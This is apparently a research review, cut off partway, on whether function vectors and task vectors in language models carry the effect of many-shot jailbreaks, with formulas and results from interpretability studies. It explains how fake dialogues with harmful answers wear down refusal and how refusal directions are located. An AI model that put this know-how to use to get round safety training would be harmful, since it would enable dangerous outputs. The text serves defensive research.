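# Do function vectors and task vectors carry harmful compliance in language models?

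## In-context learning, jailbreaks by demonstration, and how a task vector is measured

A function vector is a pattern of activity inside a language model that encodes a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. If a prompt contains a few pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "fast: slow", followed by a new word, a handful of the model's internal components together produce a vector that represents something like "give the antonym". Researchers can copy that vector and add it to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples, and the model will often give an antonym there too. A task vector is similar but uses a coarser piece of the model's internal state. Two research groups independently described function vectors and task vectors in 2023, both using harmless tasks such as giving antonyms, capital cities, plurals and translations.

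Demonstrations can also be harmful. In many-shot jailbreaking, someone fills a long prompt with a fake dialogue in which an assistant answers dangerous questions, then adds a real dangerous question at the end. A model trained to refuse such questions may then answer, and is more likely to do so as the number of examples grows. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes the technique as a special case of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from its prompt alone. If that is right, harmful examples might produce the same kind of vector that pairs of opposites do, but for the task "answer the request even if it is harmful", called the comply task here. Whether models represent this task is an open question, since harmful examples could lead a model to give a harmful answer in other ways.

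A developer who knew that a few components carry the effect of harmful examples might want to suppress them to defend against jailbreaks. But if those components also carry the effect of every other kind of example, suppressing them would take away much of what makes a long prompt useful. Anil, Durmus and colleagues warned in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (NeurIPS 2024) that if the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning share circuits, it may be hard to protect against one without harming the other. Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives an idea of how large that harm could be. Attention heads are the components that move information from one word to another. Across 12 models, the paper compares the heads that make up function vectors with "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.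 In Pythia 6.9B, a mid-sized open model, switching off the function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on prompts with a few examples, while switching off induction heads did little more damage than switching off heads at random.

The worry applies only to defences that intervene on the model's internals. A filter that screens or rewrites the prompt beforehand does not depend on what each head does, and Anthropic reports that one such technique cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. Some evidence also suggests that training can separate the two abilities. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) combined fine-tuning with cleaning up the input, which made the jailbreak much less effective while preserving the model's performance on benign in-context learning. This is only weak evidence against a complete overlap, because the fine-tuning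 may have made the model better at recognising a fake dialogue without changing the underlying carrier.

### Heads, hidden states and refusal

A transformer, the design behind practically all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, and every layer updates this vector by adding something to it. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. Two kinds of component do the adding. A multilayer perceptron works on one position at a time, while an attention head reads from other positions and adds a vector computed from what those positions hold. For the last token of a prompt, the update at layer $\ell$ is

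$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, $m_\ell$ the output of the perceptron, and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of attention head number $j$ in that layer.

The method relies on two consequences of the formula. First, the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position, and only attention heads move information between positions, so whatever the model gets from examples earlier in the prompt must arrive through attention heads. Researchers therefore search the heads for it. Second, because every component adds its output to the hidden state, an experimenter can add her own vector at any layer, and later layers will process it as if the model had produced it.

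Experimenters use this in two ways. In patching, they record an internal activation from a run on one prompt and substitute it for the corresponding activation in a run on another. If the output changes, the activation has a causal effect on it. In steering, they add a vector to the activations to change what the model does. The function-vector procedure uses patching to choose the heads and steering to test the result.

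In-context learning requires no change to the model's weights. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can use the two examples to continue with "Yellow". Researchers call each example a shot and a prompt without examples zero-shot. In this report's discussion of jailbreaks, a clean prompt is the request alone, without demonstrations or jailbreak text.

A model trained only on raw text will continue nearly anything. It learns to refuse later, when developers train it on sample conversations and with reinforcement learning to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. In the resulting chat models, a single direction in activation space, called the refusal direction, largely controls whether the model refuses. Researchers find it by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. A harmful demonstration therefore works against a trained tendency to refuse, which an antonym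 demonstration does not face. The original function-vector experiments could not have detected this difference, because none of their tasks was one that a model would decline and, as far as one can tell from the list of models, all of them were base models without refusal training.

### Extracting a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with a crude test. They averaged the hidden state at one layer over the last tokens of prompts that demonstrate the antonym task. They then added this average to the hidden state of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, while it processed a new word with no examples. GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time, so something in the hidden state evidently encodes the task. The average also contains other information, and the rest of the procedure is meant to isolate the part that produces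 the effect.

Take a task $t$ and a set $P_t$ of prompts that demonstrate it. Each prompt consists of example pairs $(x, y)$ and ends in a query $x_q$, whose correct answer $y_q$ the prompt leaves out. Todd and colleagues kept only the prompts on which the model ranked the correct answer first, so that they would be looking at in-context learning that had worked. For every head they then averaged its output at the last token:

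$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

This average is what the head typically contributes when the task is antonyms, with the particular words washed out.

The next step needs prompts that look the same and teach nothing. Shuffling the answers among the examples produces them: "hot" may now stand beside "slow", and no rule connects the left side with the right. On such a prompt $\tilde{p}$ the model usually does worse. Into this run Todd and colleagues patched the average output of one head, left everything else alone, and measured how much probability returned to the correct answer. They call the difference the causal indirect effect of the head:

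$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y_q] - f(\tilde{p})[y_q]$$

Here $f(p)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $y$ after prompt $p$. A head that scores high can restore part of the task on its own. Averaging over all shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$, and over all tasks in the collection $\mathcal{T}$, gives each head a single score, the average indirect effect or AIE:

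$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \left[\, \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for a plain average, first over the shuffled prompts of one task and then over the tasks. The heads with the highest scores form the set $\mathcal{A}$ of FV heads. It is a small set: 10 heads out of 448 in GPT-J, and 100 out of 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, or about 2% in both. They sit mostly in the early-middle layers, and they read chiefly from the answers in the example pairs. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

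$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The formulas pick the heads once, for all tasks together, and then compute a separate vector for each task. This makes the claim fairly strong, since the same heads are supposed to carry "antonym" for one task and "capital city" for another. It is therefore sensible to ask whether they could also carry "comply".

To test a vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the hidden state at the last token of a prompt that did not demonstrate the task. With the antonym vector, GPT-J's accuracy on single words without examples was 48.2%, about double its accuracy with the averaged hidden state. The averages over six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense, plurals) were as follows.

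| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with FV | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The averaged hidden state reached only 9.5% on the zero-shot prompts in GPT-J, so choosing heads accounts for most of the gain there. On 34 further tasks, the function vector brought GPT-J to 46.1% and Llama 2 to 74.2%. These effects are large but uneven. In GPT-J, the vector for capital cities reached 83.2% and the one for past tense 19.7%. The percentages are shares of the queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, though Todd and colleagues report similar results without this filter.

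Todd and colleagues inserted the antonym vector into GPT-J while it processed ordinary sentences in which someone comes across a word and explains its meaning. The model supplied the antonym in 46% to 68% of cases, depending on the sentence, against less than 3% without the vector, so the effect does not require the format of the examples. They also tested whether the vector only encodes a list of likely output words. A new vector, built to promote the 100 tokens that the antonym vector promotes most, got 4.8% accuracy, against 48.2% for the original, so the original must contain more than that list. The same test could be applied to any claimed vector for the comply task, since a vector that only made agreeable opening words more likely would be a much less interesting finding.

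Adding the vector in late layers also has a much weaker effect. Todd and colleagues take this to mean that the vector triggers a computation in the layers above rather than performing the task itself, and that late in the model too few layers remain to carry out that computation.

Applying the procedure to harmful demonstrations requires a different score and a different contrast from those used for the antonym task. An antonym query has one correct answer, and CIE measures the change in that answer's probability, but a compliant reply can open in many ways. Shuffling the answers among a set of harmful questions is a worse problem, because every example still shows an assistant that did not refuse, so the supposedly uninformative prompt may still demonstrate compliance. The choice of score and contrast can affect the study's result.

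### The task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, came to the same phenomenon from learning theory. Ordinary machine learning compresses a training set into parameters and then applies the parameters to new inputs. They asked whether in-context learning has the same two parts. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T([S,x])$ for the model's output on both together. The proposal is that

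$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ (here a learning procedure, not a set of heads) turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$ without regard to the query, and $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query without going back to the demonstrations.

In a normal run the two parts are mixed together, because every layer has access to both the demonstrations and the query. To separate them, Hendel and colleagues ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, and took the entire hidden state at the last token of one intermediate layer as the task vector. Then they ran the model on the real query alone and replaced the hidden state at the same layer and position with the task vector. Because the first run used a dummy query, the vector contained nothing about the real one. The second run had no demonstrations, so the later layers had to rely on the vector for information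 about the task. The researchers chose the layer by trying the candidates on a separate set of examples.

The experiments covered 18 tasks and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Patching in the task vector kept around 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with the full demonstrations, while the model reached 10–20% with the query alone. Vectors for the same task clustered together even when they came from different demonstrations and dummy queries.

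In the most telling experiment, Hendel and colleagues kept demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched the task vector for another task with the same inputs into the hidden state. When the demonstrations gave the next letter and the vector was for capitalising, the model capitalised 77% of the time. When the demonstrations gave the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The vector mostly determined which task the model performed, even though the prompt demonstrated a different one.

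(The name causes some confusion. Other researchers had already used "task vector" for a difference between the weights of two models, before and after fine-tuning. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and keep the name. Here it always means the hidden state.)

This procedure differs from the one for function vectors mainly in that it does not select attention heads. This makes the task vector easy to compute but imprecise, because a hidden state contains everything the model has computed at that position. That includes the task, the format, the topic, the language and, in a chat model, presumably whatever relates to refusal and the character of the speaker. If a hidden state taken after harmful demonstrations made a model comply with a clean request, it would be hard to say which of these caused the compliance. A function vector supports a narrower claim because the experimenter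 knows which heads produced it and how each one scored.

The interventions also differ, since a function vector is added to the hidden state while a task vector overwrites it. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) compared the two in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* and found that task vectors tend to work better in later layers. One explanation they offer is that adding a vector at a late layer cannot undo results the model has already computed, but overwriting can. This could matter quite a lot when the model is about to refuse a request, because overwriting the hidden state removes any refusal signal that had built up in it, whether or not the task vector encodes compliance.

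In practice, the distinction between task vectors and function vectors has blurred. For example, *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes task vectors as the residual stream at one layer, averaged over many prompts, which an experimenter then adds to a zero-shot run. That is nearly the crude test from which Todd and colleagues started. A "task vector" in a given paper may have been added to the model's activations or have replaced them, and it may come from one prompt or hundreds, so the method is worth checking.

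Later work also examines how separate examples combine into one vector, which matters for many-shot jailbreaks because their prompts contain hundreds of examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested the corresponding idea for function vectors. They blocked the model's attention so that the last token could draw on only one example at a time, extracted a small function vector for each example, and fitted the whole prompt's vector as a weighted sum of these. The sum closely matched the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and kept most of its effect on the output. The weights depended on content as well as position: in prompts that mixed clear and ambiguous examples, FV heads drew more on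 the clear ones. Most of this work used prompts of three to ten examples, with a preliminary check using twenty on two tasks, so the results may not extend to many-shot jailbreaks.

### Which heads count

The method for choosing heads has changed more than any other step since 2023. AIE requires a separate run of the model for every head on every prompt, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

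The mildest remedy is to estimate the effect of patching from gradients instead of patching. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares this shortcut, called attribution patching, with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The estimated effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.983, and the two methods agreed on 90–95% of the top 20, 50 and 150 heads. They agreed less on the rank order of all heads (0.60), probably because most heads have almost no effect and their order is close to arbitrary. The shortcut seems good enough for picking FV heads.

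Other methods choose different heads from those AIE chooses. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's answer and traces backwards how much each component contributed to it. They credited each head in proportion to the relevance that flowed through it to the words that define the task, such as "country" in an instruction to name the country of a capital. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample, and on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters it was about 500 times faster than AIE. It also raised accuracy by up to 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. Returning each head's average output to its own place in the network, instead of adding one sum at a single layer, improved accuracy by up to 0.156.

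Pham and colleagues, however, studied instructions rather than demonstrations, and they cite earlier work by Davidson and colleagues in which instructions and demonstrations engaged mostly different heads. The advantage in accuracy also applies only when one set of heads has to serve all tasks. When they chose heads separately for each task, AIE did about as well. A more awkward finding is that the two methods picked mostly different heads, and both sets worked.

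Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, arrived at something similar by another road. They first measured how each head behaves on average over a large body of text, given the kind of token it is working on. This average is the head's "mean field". On a task's demonstration prompts they then took the difference between what the head actually contributes at the last token and what its mean field predicts:

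$$r^{\ell h} = \mathbb{E}_{X \in \text{task prompts}}\left[z^{\ell h}_X\right] - \hat{z}^{\ell h}$$

Here $z^{\ell h}_X$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $X$, and $\hat{z}^{\ell h}$ is the predicted contribution. The method selects the heads with the largest differences between the two, and the sum of the differences can serve as the function vector. It takes one run per prompt and needs no shuffled prompts. Avoiding shuffled prompts looks like an advantage for harmful demonstrations, which are poorly suited to shuffling.

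Adler and colleagues compared the mean-field selection of heads with selection by AIE on six tasks, using ten heads each. In GPT-J, the two selections shared four to seven heads and performed equally well. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, they shared only two or three, and neither was reliably better. For capital cities, the AIE heads reached 91% and the mean-field heads 1%. For English-to-French translation, the summed outputs of the AIE heads scored 0%, and those of the mean-field heads scored 38%. The best result on antonyms, 82%, came from choosing heads by AIE and using the mean-field differences as the vector. Each figure is based on 120 test queries, so small gaps would mean little, but the gaps on capitals and translation are large.

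They also report that in GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, the vector for capital cities made the model name a capital on all 120 queries, but almost never the right one. The vector had set the kind of answer without the mapping from question to answer. Although that is a failure for antonyms or capitals, it might be enough for compliance, since "answer rather than refuse" is a kind of answer.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also complicates the phrase "the FV heads". It compares the heads that AIE selects with heads whose outputs represent a concept in the same way whether the prompt is open-ended or multiple-choice. The top 20 heads of each kind had almost no overlap. The heads that have a causal effect on the answer are therefore mostly not the ones that hold the format-independent representation, so a model's function vector is the wrong place to look for its general concept of a task.

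In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found heads that depend on the demonstrated task and push against the correct answer. The experiments used two artificial rule-following tasks and three small Pythia models. Removing these "cancellers" raised accuracy in all six combinations of task and model, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one combination, removing the supporting heads lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.25 (in log-probability), removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. An experimenter who removed only the whole group would have concluded that it had no effect. A group's role can also change with the task, as one that worked against the correct answer on a rule task supported it on antonyms. A method that ranks heads by the size of their effect and ignores its sign will mix the two populations. Todd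 and colleagues' procedure avoids this by taking the heads with the highest positive scores, but it also misses the cancellers. One would expect to find such opposing heads in a chat model with harmful demonstrations in its prompt.

Any claim that the heads behind harmful compliance are, or are not, the FV heads depends on how each set was selected. Two sound methods, applied to the same harmless task in the same model, can agree on as few as two heads in ten. An overlap that small between "benign" and "harmful" heads would therefore be weak evidence of separate mechanisms, unless the study selected both sets in the same way and reported how much two benign tasks overlap under that selection.

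### Three accounts

On the task account, harmful demonstrations teach the comply task, and attention heads carry it to the last token as a vector, as they do with "give the antonym". On the refusal account, the examples teach nothing new but weaken refusal. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes them as moving the model's representation of the final request away from the region associated with refusal, by an amount that depends on the number of examples. On the persona account, the model infers from the dialogue what sort of assistant is speaking and continues in that character, which fits Ackerman and Panickssery's remark that it responds "as if it were" the fake assistant.

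## The case that harmful demonstrations teach a task carried like any other

No research group has proposed the task account as a finished theory. In May 2026, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* still described the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking as unexplained. The argument for the account combines results that several groups obtained for other reasons. Harmful demonstrations become more effective as their number grows, following the same kind of curve as benign ones. Benign demonstrations work mainly through FV heads, which combine examples roughly by addition. If many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning, a long run of harmful examples should leave a function vector for the comply task at the last token.

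Harmful demonstrations trivially work by ordinary in-context learning if that only means they change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The argument depends on a stricter claim, that the same attention heads do the same job for harmful and harmless demonstrations, and the evidence for that is indirect.

### The same curve for harmful and benign examples

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of bad behaviour: answering dangerous requests, answering yes/no questions as a malevolent personality would, and insulting the user. They compared Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B on the personality questions and ran most other experiments on Claude 2.0. All of these models are now several generations old. Claude 2.0 complied with about 1% of requests concerning deception when the prompt contained eight examples, 18% when it contained 32, and 73% when it contained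 205.

Such rates reveal little while they are close to zero, so the researchers also measured how much probability a model assigned to particular harmful answers. The average negative logarithm of that probability fell with the number of examples $n$ according to a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is the value it approaches. When $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The intercept reflects the model's resistance when it has seen few examples, and the slope reflects how quickly more examples reduce that resistance.

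Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six datasets unrelated to jailbreaks, with questions on trivia, logic, common sense and similar topics. They regard this as "some evidence" that related mechanisms are at work, and leave testing specific mechanisms to others.

That caution seems right to me as a matter of logic, whoever draws the inference: a power law is a very common shape. 

Earlier work cited in the paper found that a model's loss on ordinary text also falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens. If nearly everything a model gains from context follows this shape, finding it for harmful answers rules out very little. The comparison also changes both the task and the model, because the benign tests ran on the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0, while the jailbreak tests ran on finished chat models. A more exact formula, which accounts for the number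 of examples and the size of the model together, fitted two benign datasets well but failed on the psychopathy questions. Those tests used an older family of models, so the failure may not mean much, but it counts against the idea that harmful and benign examples follow the same law in every detail.

Two other findings in the same paper support the task account better than the shape of the curve does. First, the exponents were similar across four categories of dangerous request that differed greatly in content, as expected if the examples taught one general task. Second, examples from every category except deception made Claude 2.0 comply with deception requests about as often as examples on deception did, whereas examples on discrimination alone had no such effect. A learner that infers a rule from examples would behave this way, because a narrow set fits the rule "answer questions about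 discrimination" just as well as it fits the comply task. However, transfer between topics was weaker in most other categories.

### A power law from a toy model

Anil and colleagues also derived a power law from a simplified picture of function vectors and task vectors. In the toy model, a single attention head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ examples. If $v_i$ is what the head would write after attending only to example $i$, its output is the average

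$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

and the rest of the model learns about the examples only through $h_n$. Suppose the examples are random draws from a large pool whose mean contribution is $v$. As $n$ grows, $h_n$ settles on $v$, with a random error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Errors in opposite directions cancel on average, so the main remaining effect comes from the squared error, which shrinks like $1/n$. The expected probability of a harmful answer is then

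$$\mathbb{E}[P_n] = P_\infty + \frac{c}{n} + \dots$$

where $P_\infty$ is the limit for very long prompts and $c$ depends on how much the examples vary and how sharply the model's output responds to that variation.

So a function vector is enough to produce a power law, but it isn't necessary. According to the same appendix, a simple induction circuit, which extends a repeated sequence by copying, is a special case of the toy model. The derivation therefore does not distinguish a head that encodes a task from one that copies. It also fixes the exponent at 1 under the usual loss, while the measured exponents differed between models and were larger in larger ones, so at best the toy model explains why some power law appears.

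### What fine-tuning does to the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery also found the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model Meta released in 2024, but their training changed it in a different way. When Anil and colleagues trained models to give harmless replies after up to ten harmful examples, the intercept rose but the slope hardly moved, so a long enough prompt would still have worked. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 65 examples, which flattened the slope considerably. For insults, it went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer helped the attack. The longer training prompts may explain the difference, but the models and data also differed.

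An unchanged slope fits the task account, in which safety training raises the threshold the comply signal has to reach and the signal builds up as before. A flat slope in a model that still learns from benign examples is harder to explain if the same carrier serves harmful and benign tasks. The account can still hold if the training only taught the model to recognize a fake dialogue. But the shared carrier would then matter less in practice, because a defender could block the harmful task without changing the carrier.

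### The heads behind few-shot learning

The curves don't show which components are responsible. To identify them, the account relies on *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which compares FV heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head on both functions and took the top 2% of each kind. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, a typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

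This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers, who saw few-shot accuracy fall when they removed induction heads and concluded that induction was responsible. Yin and Steinhardt separated the two by removing each kind of head while sparing the top heads of the other kind. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over many tasks, removed between 1% and 20% of heads, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also FV heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads that were not also induction heads hurt accuracy badly, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

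In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and FV heads after about 16,000. Many FV heads started as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no FV head that became an induction head. They speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract FV mechanism. If so, the two accounts of in-context learning describe stages of one development as much as competing mechanisms, and a head's label may depend on when in training it is measured.

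The choice of measure matters for the argument about jailbreaks. Few-shot accuracy depended on FV heads, but Yin and Steinhardt also used an older measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, that measure depended more on induction heads, although the difference narrowed with scale. The power law for jailbreaks describes how the log-probability of a whole harmful answer changes as the context grows. Log-probability is a loss over running text, so it resembles the older measure at least as much as it resembles accuracy on single-word answers. The curve could therefore partly reflect induction heads picking up the wording and format of the earlier replies. This problem affects the compliance rate less, so a study of the carrier would ideally report both compliance rate and log-probability.

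All 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt tested were also base models without refusal training. The largest, Llama 2 7B, had unusually low FV scores, which they tentatively attributed to its architecture. It is therefore an extrapolation to say that FV heads drive few-shot learning in a large chat model that is inclined to refuse.

### How a comply signal could grow

The additive result of Wang and colleagues supplies the link between one example and hundreds. In symbols, with $v_i$ for the small function vector of example $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight,

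$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weighted sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. Wang and colleagues fitted one set of weights $w_i$ across a batch of prompts, so the good fit does not come from adjusting the weights to each prompt. If harmful demonstrations behave in the same way, each answered request contributes a small vector pointing towards compliance, and these vectors combine.

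It would be a mistake to picture a pile that gets higher with each example. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among everything it reads, so its output is closer to an average than to a sum. Adding identical examples to an average leaves it where it was. A longer prompt can still strengthen the signal, because a head also spends attention on things other than the examples, such as the marker at the start of the text. The appendix by Anil and colleagues works this case out. With $v_0$ for what the head writes when it attends to the marker, and $r$ for the marker's attention relative to that of one example,

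$$h_n = \frac{r}{n+r}\,v_0 + \frac{n}{n+r}\,v$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $r$ is 20. Five examples then together receive 20% of the attention, and 200 examples receive 91%. The comply signal grows quickly at first and then levels off, while the averaging described earlier makes it less noisy.

The tendency of FV heads to attend more to clear examples is also relevant here. In the past-tense task, the pair "let: let" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", but "make: made" fits only the past tense. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which about a third of the examples were clear in this sense. In one test with ten examples, the clear ones received 32% of the FV heads' attention when information could not pass between examples, and 61% when it could. Swapping the internal "keys" that attention uses to find the examples removed this tendency, so it depends on what the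 examples contain.

An answered harmless question fits both ordinary helpfulness and the comply task, just as "let: let" fits both copying a word and giving its past tense. An answered harmful question is more like "make: made", which fits only the past tense, so FV heads should favour the harmful examples in a prompt that mixes the two. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) uses such mixtures to test whether both kinds of example add up along a single "comply" dimension. Even a harmful example is somewhat ambiguous, because it also fits "continue as this particular speaker".

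This account is in some tension with the jailbreak results. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra examples may become redundant once a strong task direction has formed, which would explain why performance on benign tasks often levels off. But Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in harmful answers with prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. The task account can fit both findings only if overcoming refusal takes a much stronger task direction than producing an antonym does, or if each harmful example carries only a weak signal. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the additive result, which comes from short prompts with one-word answers.

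Wang and colleagues' main results come from the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, but their six models also included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model in which Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the jailbreak curve. Both halves of the argument have some support in that model, so it would be a natural place to look for a comply vector.

### Late heads that copy

In-context learning could also produce harmful behaviour without any task vector. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models classification prompts whose labels were all consistently wrong, such as "negative" for every positive review. With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with correct labels. They then applied the model's final output step to its hidden state after each layer, which shows what it would answer if it stopped there. Accuracy was similar with correct and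 false labels until roughly halfway through the network, then diverged.

Attention heads in the later layers caused most of the accuracy gap between correct and false labels in GPT-J. When Halawi and colleagues switched these heads off, average accuracy with false labels rose from 37% to 48%, while accuracy with correct labels fell by about one point. Switching off the late perceptrons changed little. The researchers traced part of the effect to "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the query and make those labels more likely. Removing five such heads, chosen on a toy dataset, closed an average of 38.9% of the gap across 14 other datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect.

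This looks like a different mechanism from the one the task account requires. The heads sit late in the network, they copy, and removing them leaves in-context learning from correct demonstrations almost intact. Halawi and colleagues conclude that models often process benign and harmful behaviour differently. If that held for jailbreaks, a developer could easily remove the harmful influence with little risk of damaging ordinary in-context learning.

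But with false labels, the prompt already contains the wrong answer for the model to copy, whereas it does not contain the answer to a new dangerous question. Copying heads could at most supply the form of a compliant reply, such as its opening words. That might be enough to lead an undecided model to answer rather than refuse, but the content would have to come from somewhere else. The models tested also lacked strong refusal training, and the effect varied between them. In GPT-NeoX, switching off the late heads did not improve accuracy with false labels.

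The late split is weaker evidence against a task vector than it appears, because Todd and colleagues interpreted their function vectors as triggering computations in later layers. A model could therefore encode a false task early and only show it in its provisional answers later. The result of removing the five heads is stronger evidence, but it leaves about three fifths of the gap unexplained, and Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other components. The model could easily be using both copying and task vectors.

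### What the task account predicts

If this account is right, an experimenter should be able to choose FV heads using benign tasks alone, average each head's outputs after harmful demonstrations, and sum the averages into a usable vector. Choosing the heads on harmful prompts would make the test too easy to pass, since it could pick up any component that affects refusal. Vectors from different harmful topics should point in similar directions, and a weighted sum of single-example vectors should approximate the vector for a long prompt. The vector should also differ from those taken after the same questions with refusals as answers and after harmless questions with helpful answers. These comparisons matter because the model learns more than compliance from a long dialogue. Anil and colleagues found that when unfamiliar words marked the two speakers, the model's internal representation of those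 words came to resemble that of the normal speaker labels within a few exchanges. A vector taken from harmful dialogues may contain some of this information about format.

Adding the comply vector to a clean prompt should raise harmful compliance, even on topics the demonstrations did not cover. Patching the average outputs of the FV heads into a run with uninformative examples should do the same. The effect should be larger for vectors from longer prompts, up to the point where the signal levels off. A benign task vector of equal length should not have this effect. Function vectors work poorly in late layers, so a comply vector that worked only there would fit this account poorly.

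Ablation is the clearest way to distinguish the task account from late copying. If the task account is right, removing FV heads should weaken a many-shot jailbreak about as much as it weakens benign few-shot learning, while removing late copying heads, or induction heads with low FV scores, should have little effect. FV heads should also matter for what the model learns from examples and much less for how it responds without them, so removing them should flatten the slope of the power law but leave the rate of compliance without examples roughly unchanged. If removing them ruined few-shot translation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but left the jailbreak curve as steep as before, the task account would be wrong for that model.

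## The case that jailbreaks weaken refusal rather than add a task

A chat model answers nearly every request by default, so a jailbreak only has to stop it from refusing. On this account, harmful demonstrations don't create a separate task of complying for attention heads to carry. A vector taken from those demonstrations might still make the model comply with a harmful request given without them, but only by weakening refusal.

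The idea that jailbreaks weaken refusal is simpler than the idea that they add a task. It also starts from better-established findings, because researchers can already measure and manipulate refusal inside a model. However, they have done so mostly with other kinds of jailbreak, which weakens the case.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded its hidden states at the end of the prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

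$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state for instruction $x$. Averaging reduces the influence of particular topics, so $r$ should mostly contain whatever separates the two sets. The subtraction gives one candidate for each layer and token position, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. The strength of the refusal signal in any hidden state $h$ is $h \cdot \hat{r}$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one.

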